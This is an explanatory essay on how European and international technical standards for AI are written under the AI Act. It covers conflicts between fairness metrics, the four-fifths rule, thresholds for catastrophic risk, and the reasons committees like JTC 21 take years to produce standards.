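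More openness would still leave private committees writing rules that affect fundamental rights. Voters might learn from published minutes who had decided how much unfairness was acceptable, but they couldn't remove those people. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes that EU product laws be detailed enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation, and that those bodies not define ethical values or fundamental rights. A Commission board would check that each new proposal didn't delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. Elected politicians would then make these decisions, and would have to agree on details that they left to the standards bodies in the AI Act.

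The EU is revising its general law on standards. According to the EESC (2026), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, a Commission official told a hearing in March that the revision should put the Court's rulings on free access into practice. The Commission has since proposed a new regulation. According to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), the proposal's main elements include new requirements on transparency and inclusivity and changes to make standards more accessible. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, so it will probably come too late to open up the drafting of the first AI standards.

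## Can a technical committee settle questions of value?

Even a more open and balanced committee would face some questions that no test can settle. Engineers can measure how hot a phone charger gets and how much heat burns skin. They can also measure how many qualified applicants a recruitment tool rejects, but not how many rejections are acceptable or which group should bear them. The problem is clearest with fairness, because researchers have proved that several sensible measures of it conflict.

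### One recruitment tool, three measures

Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for jobs through the screening software from the earlier examples. The software accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in each group, but the first group has more qualified people:

| | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and accepted | 40 | 16 |
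| Unqualified and accepted | 10 | 16 |
| All accepted | 50 | 32 |
| Qualified share of those accepted | 80% | 50% |

The software is fair as measured by its error rates. In both groups, a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of getting through and an unqualified applicant has a 20% chance.

The employer sees a different result, because 80% of the people the software accepts from the first group are qualified, compared with only half from the second. After a few months of interviews, recruiters might start to distrust the software's recommendations for the second group, which would hurt the 16 qualified people in it.

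The acceptance rates also differ, at 50% and 32%. Under the American **four-fifths rule**, a rule of thumb for hiring, a group's acceptance rate may indicate discrimination if it is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate. The software fails this test because the second rate is 64% of the first.

The company could try using a different cutoff score for the second group. These are plausible results, with the first group's left as they are:

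| Cutoff for the second group | Accepted | Qualified share of those accepted | Qualified applicants who get through | Unqualified applicants who get through | Ratio of acceptance rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 32 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 0.64 |
| Lower | 40 | 43% | 85% | 29% | 0.80 |
| Higher | 10 | 80% | 40% | 2.5% | 0.20 |

The lower cutoff satisfies the four-fifths rule, but it gives an unqualified person a better chance of acceptance in the second group than in the first. With the higher cutoff, acceptance means the same thing to an employer in both groups, but the software rejects 12 of the 20 qualified people in the second group.

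### Why a better tool would not remove the conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) shows in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that one equation connects these measures. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified (the base rate), PPV the qualified share of those accepted, FPR the share of unqualified people accepted, and FNR the share of qualified people rejected. Then:

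FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting the people in each category. In the first group, p/(1 − p) is 1, so FPR is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. In the second group, p/(1 − p) is 0.25. If the software accepts 80% of the qualified people there, and 80% of those it accepts are qualified, FPR must be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. The software would then accept unqualified people in the first group four times as often as in the second. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot match all three quantities across the groups.

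In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions. In each group, about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of being qualified should be qualified, and likewise for other probabilities. The average score of qualified people should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of unqualified people. A tool can meet all three conditions only if both groups have the same proportion of qualified people or it predicts perfectly. Even meeting them approximately requires being close to one of these cases.

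The proof assumes that the tool's probability for every type of applicant is exact, so better data would not remove the conflict unless it removed nearly all uncertainty. The proof also applies to a human recruiter who scores applicants. Even a tool that made no mistakes would fail the four-fifths rule, because it would accept 50 people from the first group and 20 from the second, a ratio of 0.4, which is worse than the original tool's.

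A public dispute in the United States had already shown the conflict in practice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that black and white defendants with a high-risk rating were equally likely to reoffend. Chouldechova used ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were right. Because 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in the data reoffended, the error rates for the two groups had to differ at any cutoff where Northpointe's claim held.

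### What the numbers leave open

Choosing a measure means deciding who should bear the tool's mistakes. A qualified person in the second group has reason to care about their chance of getting through, while an employer may care more about how many of the people it interviews are qualified. Someone who thinks the second group has been shut out of good jobs for too long may look at acceptance rates. All three could agree on every figure in the tables and still disagree about the cutoff. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend a way to resolve the conflict, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

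The base rates can also contain a judgment. If an employer treats a gap in work history as a disqualification, fewer women returning from maternity leave count as qualified. Data on reoffending often count new arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol.

Experts can still narrow the choice. Chouldechova considers equal acceptance rates well suited to some decisions about jobs and university places, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Goodman (2023), in *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box*, gives the example of AI that detects COVID-19. Missing an infected patient can be fatal, so the tool should miss fewer cases even if it raises more false alarms.

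The direction of a trade-off is often easier to agree on than its size. Estimates that Chouldechova cites put the harm of missing a reoffender at 2.6 to more than 15 times that of wrongly rating someone high-risk. A court that wanted to minimise total harm would treat a defendant as high-risk if the chance of reoffending was above about 28% using the lower figure, or about 6% using a figure of 15. The experts' disagreement therefore affects how the court would treat people between those two cutoffs, most of whom would not reoffend.

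Every safety standard contains value judgments, so the difference between AI standards and others is partly one of degree. A committee that writes a standard for children's booster seats has to decide how much extra protection is worth how much extra money. But the Ada Lovelace Institute points out that the measures, tests and remedies for booster seats are well understood. People also agree on what an injury is, and making a seat safer for one child doesn't make it more dangerous for another. In the recruitment example, however, any change of cutoff that helps one person harms somebody else.

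### Language models make the choice harder

With a language model, there is no single ratio to check, and often no correct answer. Suppose a teacher asks one for a hundred short stories about nurses. Half the nurses could be men, the share of men could match that of the profession in the teacher's country, or the model could avoid mentioning the nurses' sex. The stories aren't predictions, so nobody can check them against later events to see which policy was correct.

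Roberts and Ziosi distinguish harms of allocation, such as losing a job opportunity, from harms of representation, such as stereotypes. Discrimination law differs between countries and may not cover harmful stereotypes, so a committee that wants to address harms of representation has less law to guide it. Roberts and Ziosi also report that experts agree much less about fairness in language models than about fairness in tools built for one task. This disagreement is a problem for organisations that can only publish what their members agree on.

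The same model may also need to behave differently in different uses. It should probably ignore an applicant's sex when it ranks CVs, but a model that ignored a patient's sex when giving medical advice could miss an important difference in symptoms. A standard for the CV-ranking product could address the first case, but a standard for the underlying model would have to cover both, along with uses nobody on the committee had thought of.

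### How the existing standards handle fairness

ISO and IEC have mostly avoided the moral question. Their 2021 technical report on bias, ISO/IEC TR 24027, treats bias as a kind of accuracy problem and doesn't directly address fairness, according to Roberts and Ziosi.

A committee knows how to measure accuracy, but accuracy would be a poor substitute for fairness in the recruitment example. The software makes the right decision about 80 of the 100 people in each group, so it would pass a test of equal accuracy while failing the four-fifths rule. The higher cutoff would reject most of the qualified people in the second group, yet raise the software's accuracy for that group to 86%, because it would also reject almost all the unqualified people, who are the large majority.

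ISO/IEC TS 12791, from 2024, discusses where bias comes from, statistical measures of it, and methods for treating it. A company can use it to find out whether its software has unequal acceptance rates and to choose a remedy, but a list of measures doesn't establish which one should take priority. TS 12791 also isn't specifically about language models. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted in 2023 that one of the European work items listed "trustworthiness characteristics" for AI with only "example metrics".

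One would expect a list like this from the way the committees work. One expert told Roberts and Ziosi that standards bodies have no tradition of dealing with social questions and concentrate on defining a proper procedure. Members have to express their disagreements in technical terms, even when they vote against a draft. A country that thinks a fairness measure is unjust therefore has to find a technical objection, or present a conflict with its equality law as one. If countries prefer different measures, the easiest way to reach consensus is to include them all.

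The European committee can't avoid questions of value so easily, because the AI Act is meant to protect fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias and take steps to prevent it. *Standardised bias?*, a commentary on this duty, notes that the Act leaves much of the technical detail to the standards bodies. They have little relevant experience. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that harmonised standards and the CE mark, the label on toys and electrical goods sold in Europe, had never before been used to show that a product respects fundamental rights. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, warned that it would be difficult to write precise standards for discrimination, invasion of privacy and other non-physical harms.

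### Would the four-fifths rule be illegal in the UK?

One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees claimed that a standard based on the four-fifths rule would be illegal to deploy under UK equality law. If so, a single international test of fairness could force companies to break the law in a member country.

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 covers discrimination in hiring, including automated shortlisting, as Lewis Silkin's *AI, recruitment and the law* explains. The Act forbids direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. It also forbids indirect discrimination, where a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Act sets no numerical limit for either.

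These provisions do not appear to stop an employer from calculating a ratio of acceptance rates and investigating when it falls below 0.8. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, even suggests in *Fairness, bias and discrimination* that organisations ask the developers of such tools what fairness testing they have done.

Lowering the cutoff for one group to correct the ratio creates a legal problem for the employer. If the second group in the example were women, the software would accept eight more of them than before because of their sex, while rejecting men with the same scores. The Act has an exception that lets an employer prefer someone from an underrepresented group, but *Positive Action vs Positive Discrimination*, a guide by the law firm DavidsonMorris, explains that it covers only equally qualified candidates. A standing rule of preferring one group falls outside the exception.

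The interviewee was therefore right about one way of meeting a four-fifths standard, but wrong if the standard used the ratio only as a warning sign. An employer could also respond lawfully by removing a criterion that the job doesn't need, such as an unbroken work history. The claim also overstates the contrast with American law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores for different races or sexes, and a company that falls below four-fifths may still defend its test by showing that the test is job-related.

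A British employer that passed the test would have little protection, though. A rule that produced a ratio of 0.85 could still be indirect discrimination if the employer had no good reason for it. An international standard could require companies to calculate the ratio, but it couldn't guarantee that 0.8 would be legally enough in every country.

The US government is now turning against the four-fifths rule. In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the guidelines that contain it. NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* reports that the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines' approach to unequal outcomes was inconsistent with the main federal law on employment discrimination. The government dropped the guidelines from its rules for federal hiring on 31 July. The commission that enforces the law for private employers planned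 to rescind parts of them in November, according to National Law Review, but doesn't appear to have issued a final rule by early December. If an ISO committee had adopted four-fifths as the international measure of fairness, its standard would now contain a rule that the US is abandoning because of a disagreement about what equality law should require.

### Who decides how much catastrophic risk is acceptable?

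A standard meant to stop dangerous releases would have to set the level of risk at which a developer must stop, and people disagree about that level, just as they disagree about fairness. They may disagree less about safety in general, since almost everyone wants fewer disasters.

Other industries have such levels. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American limit for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely, which is one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the usual principle is to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, so someone again has to judge how much money a given reduction is worth. The Federal Aviation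 Administration sets the aviation limit, and manufacturers have to meet it.

Frontier AI developers mostly set their own limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI (2024)* found that companies did not seem to use risk thresholds for important decisions about releasing models. They used capability thresholds, such as how much a model could help someone acquire a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues report that this was still the usual practice in 2026. A capability threshold is easier to test, but it only partly indicates the danger, which also depends on who might misuse the model and what safeguards exist. It also makes the value judgment harder to see, because a developer can report that its model is below the threshold without explaining what chance of disaster the threshold allows.

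Suppose testers could show that releasing a model would add a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an attack that killed a million people. That is ten deaths a year on average. If the model also helped doctors save 50 lives a year, release would, on average, prevent more deaths than it caused. Someone could still object that the people at risk never agreed to the gamble, or that a million deaths at once could do lasting damage to a society that scattered deaths would not. More accurate testing would improve the estimates without answering these objections.

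Choosing a baseline can involve the same kind of judgment. Developers often ask how much risk a model adds to what already exists. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. If each new model is allowed to add 10% to the risk of the one before it, ten releases could multiply the risk by about 2.6 even though each would pass. A fixed limit would prevent this, but someone would have to decide where to set it.

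A committee would also have to decide how to combine different kinds of risk. A model might be very unlikely to help with a biological attack but fairly likely to discriminate against job applicants. These risks have no obvious common unit, and Ziosi and colleagues note that it remains unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. ISO's risk management vocabulary and ISO/IEC 42001 both leave such criteria to each organisation.

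### Writing rules for the choice instead of making it

Standards bodies could try to regulate how a company makes these choices. Some of the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed thought standards could give more general technical guidance but should not prescribe an ethical position. Under a procedural standard, the screening company might have to identify the groups its software could disadvantage, calculate several measures of fairness for each cutoff, consult applicants and record why it chose a particular cutoff.

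This would be better than a company never noticing that it had made a choice. But one company could choose the lower cutoff and another the higher one, and both could follow the procedure faithfully. Following the procedure also requires somebody to decide which groups the company should compare and whom it should consult. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for involving the people affected remain limited or little used.

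Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a stronger version in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024). They want standards to require a minimum of testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people with the legitimacy to make difficult moral choices can do so locally. The provider of the screening software would have to publish something like the tables above. An employer could then choose a cutoff suited to the job and to national law, and a trade union or equality body could challenge the cutoff.

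Unlike a purely procedural standard, a disclosure requirement limits what a provider can decide in secret. It works less well if the local decision-maker is an employer that mainly wants to save time and the rejected applicants have no say. The committee also still has to choose which figures providers must publish. If it required only accuracy figures, the software in the example would look fair.

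New York City has tried something similar. Since 2023, it has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The summary includes ratios of acceptance rates, but the law sets no minimum ratio. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law let employers decide whether it covered their tools, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken it. This is weak evidence against disclosure in general, but it suggests that a standard would need a clear scope and someone to enforce it.

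Local choice makes even less sense for catastrophic risk. A hospital can decide whether a model is fair enough for its patients, but it can't decide whether the model is safe enough for everyone who might die in an attack that another customer planned with it. Disclosure would help a government judge the risk, but the government could act on what it learned only if it had the power to stop a release.

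### Widening the committee, or taking the choice elsewhere

Another response is to add more civil society groups and affected people to committees whose members come mostly from industry. They might notice the problem with work history or insist that the standard compare more than one measure, but they couldn't make the measures compatible. An equality body and an association of small employers could each have good reasons for preferring a different cutoff, and neither has a mandate from the applicants to trade one kind of error for another. An international committee also has to satisfy countries with different equality laws, so a wider membership may only produce a longer list of measures. The Ada Lovelace Institute favours more participation but concluded that neither the AI Act nor its standards were likely to answer the political questions the Act raises.

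Legislators have a better claim than technical committees to settle questions of value, and European product law already has a way to divide the work between the two. The EU's toy safety directive limits how much of certain hazardous chemicals a toy may release, and a harmonised standard, EN 71-3, sets out how to test for them. Goodman notes that European Commission guidance treats the maximum exposure to a hazard as a political choice that should not be left to standards bodies. Yet the AI Act sets no figure for accuracy or remaining risk.

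Lawmakers had some reason to avoid numerical limits. A toymaker can measure the lead in its paint, but the acceptable difference between groups' acceptance rates depends on the job, the applicants and the cause of the difference. A legal minimum of 0.8 for the ratio between those rates might also encourage companies to stop improving their software once it met the minimum. Sector regulators could set narrower rules, for instance for hiring or medical diagnosis, and change those that worked badly. But these rules would leave gaps for general-purpose models, which don't belong to any one sector.

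Goodman proposes starting with individual cases in a regulatory sandbox, where a company develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision. Over time, the regulator's decisions could become conventions that other companies follow. A public authority would make the judgments based on the facts of each case, but the earliest companies would get little guidance, and the applicants would still need some way to be heard.

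Courts would decide some of the remaining cases, since following a standard is not a complete defence. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that expert witnesses help courts decide what was reasonable in medical cases. They could do the same if a rejected applicant sued over software that met every standard. Litigation is much less useful for a catastrophe, because a court usually acts after the harm.

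A legislature could more easily justify a numerical limit on catastrophic risk than one on unfairness, because a biological attack would be equally bad whichever sector the model's customers came from. It would still have to decide how much benefit to give up for added safety, and it would need a way to estimate very small probabilities. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 sets such a limit, so developers still choose their own.

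## Why do standards take years, and can the work be sped up?

Standards take years even when nobody disagrees about values, though arguments about fairness or acceptable risk can hold up a committee for months. JTC 21 has existed since 2021, but by late October 2026 only one of its standards gave companies a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The EU postponed the Act's main duties partly because the other standards weren't ready.

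### How long a standard takes

Until the rules changed in October 2026, an ISO committee put each new project on a track of 18, 24 or 36 months. The shorter tracks suited revisions and projects that began with a nearly finished text.

Actual durations are often longer. ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment, came out about three years after SC 42 decided to ask its members whether they wanted it. European standards take six years on average, according to a Commission estimate in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Smith notes that the revision of the European cement standard has been under way for more than a decade. These figures are only roughly comparable because they aren't all measured from the same starting point.

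Voting accounts for a minority of this time. Under the rules that applied until October 2026, ISO's members normally had 12 weeks to vote on a proposal and at least 8 to comment on a committee draft. The enquiry draft took 8 weeks for translation and 12 for the vote, and the final vote took another 8. If every stage succeeded the first time, that came to 48 weeks, or about 11 months. The other two years of a 36-month project went on writing, answering comments and waiting for meetings.

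Writing a standard is slow because standards bodies don't employ the people who write it. If a draft needs 2,000 hours of work, five experts who can each spare five hours a week will need 80 weeks. If the same five agreed with each other and worked on it full time, they could finish in about 10 weeks.

Comments take time too, since the committee has to respond to all of them. A group that receives 1,000 comments and resolves 15 an hour needs about 67 hours of meetings, or about eight months of weekly two-hour calls. Some of those hours are wasted if new members reopen questions that were nearly settled.

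### Holding out for a better result

Some delay is deliberate. Suppose two companies have each built a product around their own design, and a committee can choose only one design as the standard. The winner will earn 10, and the loser will have to change its product and earn 6. Every month without a standard costs each company 0.5.

Either company could end the argument today by accepting 6. But winning is worth 4 more than losing, so holding out for another month is worthwhile if the rival has more than a one-in-eight chance of giving in during that month. In equilibrium, where neither company can gain by changing its plan, each gives in at a rate of about one in eight per month, and the argument lasts four months on average.

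Waiting costs each company an average of 2, which cancels out its expected gain from holding out. Each ends up with an average of 6, the same as if it had surrendered at once, whereas a coin toss on the first day would have given each an average of 8. If winning were worth 8 more than losing, the standoff would last eight months on average.

*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) models deadlock in a standards committee as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give up first. The model applies to committees whose members cannot pay each other off or find a real compromise. Some of the delay is useful in this model, because a company that knows its design is good may hold out longer, which makes the better design more likely to win. Whether a coin toss would be better than waiting depends on how much the quality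 of the winning design matters. A neutral party who can break deadlocks may improve on both, even without knowing which design is better.

### What happened when business joined the Internet's committees

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) measured this kind of delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the protocols that run the Internet. In the early 1990s, the IETF was changing from a small, mostly academic community into one where companies had a lot of money at stake. The private sector's share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001.

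Simply comparing committees with many and few business members could mislead, because companies may be drawn to the hardest technical problems. Simcoe therefore compared the IETF's standards with the informational and experimental documents that its working groups also publish, which go through the same process but don't receive the IETF's endorsement. A slow chair or a difficult technology should delay both kinds of document, but companies have much more reason to fight over standards, because only standards specify what they should build.

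The study covered 2,601 drafts that 249 working groups received between 1993 and 2003. Simcoe counted the days from a draft's first submission to its last revision. The study measured business involvement by the share of commercial organisations among the email domains on each group's mailing list. Simcoe called this share the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

Standards took an average of 774 days, compared with 595 for published documents that were not endorsed as standards. Each additional percentage point of business involvement added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the unendorsed documents. Business involvement grew by about 30 points over the period, which implies about 234 extra days, or nearly eight months, for a typical standard.

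The size of the effect depends on the method. Simcoe's estimate fell to 5.4 days in a comparison limited to documents from the same working group, and to 4.2 days without the unendorsed documents. Because authors might have moved controversial drafts off the standards track, Simcoe also inferred their original intentions from the number of binding words, such as "must", in the first draft. That version gave 12.3 days. The same 30-point rise would therefore have added between four months and a year. All these estimates point in the same direction, which is fairly convincing evidence that conflicts over money slowed the committees down.

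Something besides commercial conflict was also delaying everything the IETF published. The unendorsed documents were also taking longer, by about 31 more days each year, compared with 49 for the standards.

The gap between standards and other documents was also about five months larger when an author came from a university or non-profit. Simcoe attributes this to such authors usually working on only one or two standards, which leaves them little to trade. A large company can give way on one standard in return for support on another. Consumer groups and trade unions in JTC 21 may have the same difficulty, especially when defending a fundamental right they don't feel free to bargain away.

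The IETF has no national votes, and anyone can submit a draft. A chair decides whether a group has reached "rough consensus". IETF standards still took more than two years on average, so replacing ISO's voting rules with looser ones probably wouldn't make AI standards quick.

Some companies may have less reason to agree quickly on AI standards than they had on internet standards. Internet companies wanted a protocol they could build on, so delay cost them money. A company that dislikes the AI Act's duties may be happy to wait if a late standard means the duties also come later. In the example above, its monthly cost of delay would be zero or even negative, so it would have no reason to give in. Nobody has shown that a company slowed JTC 21 down for this reason, but the EU did postpone the duties when the standards were late.

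### The AI Act timetable

CEN and CENELEC founded JTC 21 in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, two months after the Commission had proposed the AI Act. The Commission's formal request for standards came almost two years later:

| Date | Event | Months since the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards | 0 |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act | 14 |
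| February 2025 | Commission officials review all the drafts | 21 |
| April 2025 | JTC 21 misses the first deadline | 23 |
| June 2025 | The Commission replaces its request | 25 |
| August 2025 | JTC 21 misses the second deadline | 27 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures | 29 |
| 8 July 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk duties | 38 |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 | 38 |
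| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 becomes the first AI standard with legal effect | 41 |

The original schedule gave JTC 21 only 23 months to write standards on ten subjects, and the law they had to support wasn't final for the first 14 months. The committee could start from the Commission's proposal, and politicians had agreed on the main points by December 2023, but it couldn't match its clauses to the Act's final wording until summer 2024. The schedule also left only two months after the Commission's review of the drafts to correct anything officials objected to.

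The new request in June 2025 extended the deadline by only four months, two of which had already passed. Smith wrote in 2025 that CEN and CENELEC already expected to adopt the standards in 2026, so the new deadline was unlikely to be met from the start.

### The emergency package of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met on 14–16 October 2025 and agreed on what they called an exceptional package, meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes.

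First, the boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee. This group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. Second, a draft that passed the public enquiry could go to publication without the usual final vote. JTC 21 would immediately begin preparing the next version of the standard and deal with the enquiry comments there.

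The second change matters most to outsiders. For example, an equality body might read the draft standard on bias during the enquiry and comment that it doesn't require providers to test how recruitment software treats gaps in work history. Normally, the committee would have to consider this comment before publishing the standard. Under the package, if enough countries voted yes, the standard could be published without the test. Companies that followed it could have a presumption of conformity until the next version appeared, perhaps years later.

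A national body that thought the comment was important could still vote against the draft, but it would have to choose between accepting a standard with a known gap and helping to delay one that companies badly needed. Under the ordinary procedure, it can support the draft and get the gap fixed before publication.

The measures came during a wider dispute within the committee. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, a blog post for the UK's AI Standards Hub, Smith describes "heated debates" over working methods, participation rules and governance among hundreds of experts from 35 countries. Smith attributes the debates to tension between meeting the legal deadline and producing technically sound standards with broad support, but doesn't say who took which side.

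CEN and CENELEC defended the package as temporary and limited. They said they had consulted their institutional partners and the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. They added that the working groups would still see every draft, and that the public enquiry would remain open to all national members and interested parties.

This defence is stronger against the charge of secrecy than against the charge of unequal influence. The working groups could comment on the six drafts, but a few people would already have chosen the structure and most of the wording. Picking people who were already active was sensible, since newcomers take so long to learn the procedure, but it also favoured the organisations that could afford to be active.

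The package hasn't produced quick results. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, lists all the requested standards except EN 18286 as still in development. That leaves the other nine subjects in the Commission's request, from risk management to conformity assessment, without a cited standard. The cybersecurity text, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), was on sale as a draft in July. Some standards may still come out before the end of the year, but the full set almost certainly won't.

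### Postponing the law

The EU had planned to apply the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. It postponed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

Besides late standards, the amendment's reasons for changing the dates include missing guidance and common specifications, and delays in setting up the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the Act. It concludes that keeping the old dates would have raised companies' costs unjustifiably.

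The Radio Equipment Directive, an earlier EU law, shows what happens when legal requirements are due to take effect before the standards are ready. It includes cybersecurity requirements for connected devices, but for a long time some of these requirements had no harmonised standard. According to Smith, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment until the EU accepted a set of standards in 2025 that let them assess their own products.

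In November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the AI Act's duties to the standards. The duties would have started a fixed number of months after the Commission confirmed that the necessary support was available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. That would have protected companies from complying without standards, but it would also have rewarded anyone who slowed the standards down. The final law starts the duties on those two dates, so stalling the standards gains a company time only if lawmakers postpone the duties again.

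The new schedule leaves a little room for further delay. The Commission took three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If CEN and CENELEC adopted the remaining standards at the end of December 2026 and the Commission worked at the same speed, companies would have them by the end of March 2027, eight months before the first duties apply. If adoption slipped by six months, companies would have only two months to change their products, and many would have to start work from the drafts.

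### What caused the delay?

The formal stages after drafting were not the main reason EN 18286 was late. CEN and CENELEC launched the public enquiry in autumn 2025, about 30 months after the Commission's request. They adopted the standard about eight months later, and it took legal effect three months after that. Even if the enquiry, the revisions and the Commission's review had taken no time, the standard would have missed both deadlines.

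A dispute explains much of the time before the enquiry. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that the fight over whether to use ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the quality management work by more than a year. Without that delay, the enquiry might have begun in autumn 2024, and CEN and CENELEC might have adopted the standard in the summer of 2025, just in time for the second deadline. But the committee could hardly have skipped the dispute, because it determined whether the standard would follow the companies' objectives or the law's. An early, definite answer from the Commission might have shortened it.

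Standards on the other nine subjects are later still, and the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 can't explain all of the delay. Novelty probably matters more for them. Smith notes that the Act asks for standards in areas that have no established state of the art. Companies have run quality management systems for decades, so JTC 21 could adapt a familiar kind of document, which may be why it finished that standard first. It had no equally well-tested precedent for human oversight of AI or for the robustness of a system that keeps learning.

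**Staffing** is harder to assess, because no public record shows how many hours went into each draft. In the October package, the boards' main remedy for the six worst delays was to give the writing to a small group, which suggests they thought the drafts suffered from too little concentrated work, too much argument, or both. Smith also lists the standards bodies' limited resources among the causes.

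The scale and timing of the request made every other problem worse. If European standards take six years on average, the Commission was asking JTC 21 to work about three times as fast as usual on ten connected subjects, several of which needed many of the same experts. Compared with that average, EN 18286 was quick, taking less than three and a half years despite the dispute, a change in the request and a law that wasn't final when the work began.

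The deadline was a large part of the problem. EU lawmakers set dates for the Act's duties with little evidence that a committee could write the standards by then, and they had warnings from other laws. Smith mentions delays under the EU's rules on medical devices, machinery and radio equipment. A more realistic schedule would have avoided the embarrassment of two missed deadlines, but companies and the public would still have had to wait for the standards.

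### Shortcuts and what they leave out

Standards bodies already have several ways to publish faster. The simplest is to publish something less than a full standard, such as a Technical Specification, which skips the enquiry. ISO and IEC have also long used the publicly available specification (PAS) for urgent needs. The committee can approve a PAS by a simple majority, but it is meant to last only a few years.

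A **fast track** skips the stages before the enquiry. A national body or an approved outside organisation submits a finished text, which goes straight to a vote of all the national bodies. JTC 1 has a similar route that lets industry consortia turn their own publicly available specifications into international standards. Both routes save most of the drafting time, the largest part of the total, but they work only if somebody has already written a suitable document.

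The best-known fast-track case shows how much the early stages can matter. In December 2006, the industry association Ecma International submitted Office Open XML, the file format of Microsoft Office, in a text of more than 6,000 pages. It failed the first vote, in September 2007, because only 53% of the participating members that voted were in favour, when two-thirds were needed, and 26% of all votes were negative, when the limit was a quarter.

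The national bodies had sent in thousands of comments. Their delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008, discussed a small part of the proposed changes and settled most of the rest in a single vote. Enough countries then changed their position for the standard to pass. South Africa, Brazil, India and Venezuela appealed unsuccessfully. The fast track saved time, but delegates had to do in a week what a working group might have done over a year or two, and several countries came away convinced that the process had been unfair.

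Each shortcut removes a different kind of scrutiny:

| Shortcut | What it leaves out | Who loses influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical Specification | The enquiry | Countries outside the committee |
| PAS published by a committee | The enquiry and the two-thirds majority | Countries outside the committee and a large minority inside it |
| Fast track | The working and committee drafts | Anyone who didn't help write the original text |
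| JTC 21's emergency package | Open drafting of six texts, the final vote, and changes in response to the enquiry | Experts outside the drafting group and people who comment at the enquiry |

Companies with staff on many committees lose the least from these shortcuts. They can help write the original text in a consortium, join a small drafting group or persuade several countries before the only vote. A charity that relies on the public enquiry has fewer chances to influence a standard, and the emergency package weakens that enquiry.

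Skipping the final vote also saves little time, since its eight weeks are only about 5% of the 41 months that EN 18286 took. The package probably saves more by postponing the answers to comments, which can take a committee months, but outsiders also have the most to lose from that delay.

### The plan to change the EU's rules

On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a new law to replace Regulation 1025/2012, which governs European standard-setting. The Commission estimates that the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026).

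The proposal would set clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests and clarify when the Commission can use common specifications as a fallback. It would also let companies use "interim deliverables" to help show that they comply while the full standard is being developed. Other standards organisations could contribute where the need is urgent or highly specialised, and the EU could, under certain conditions, make more use of technical specifications from outside the official European bodies.

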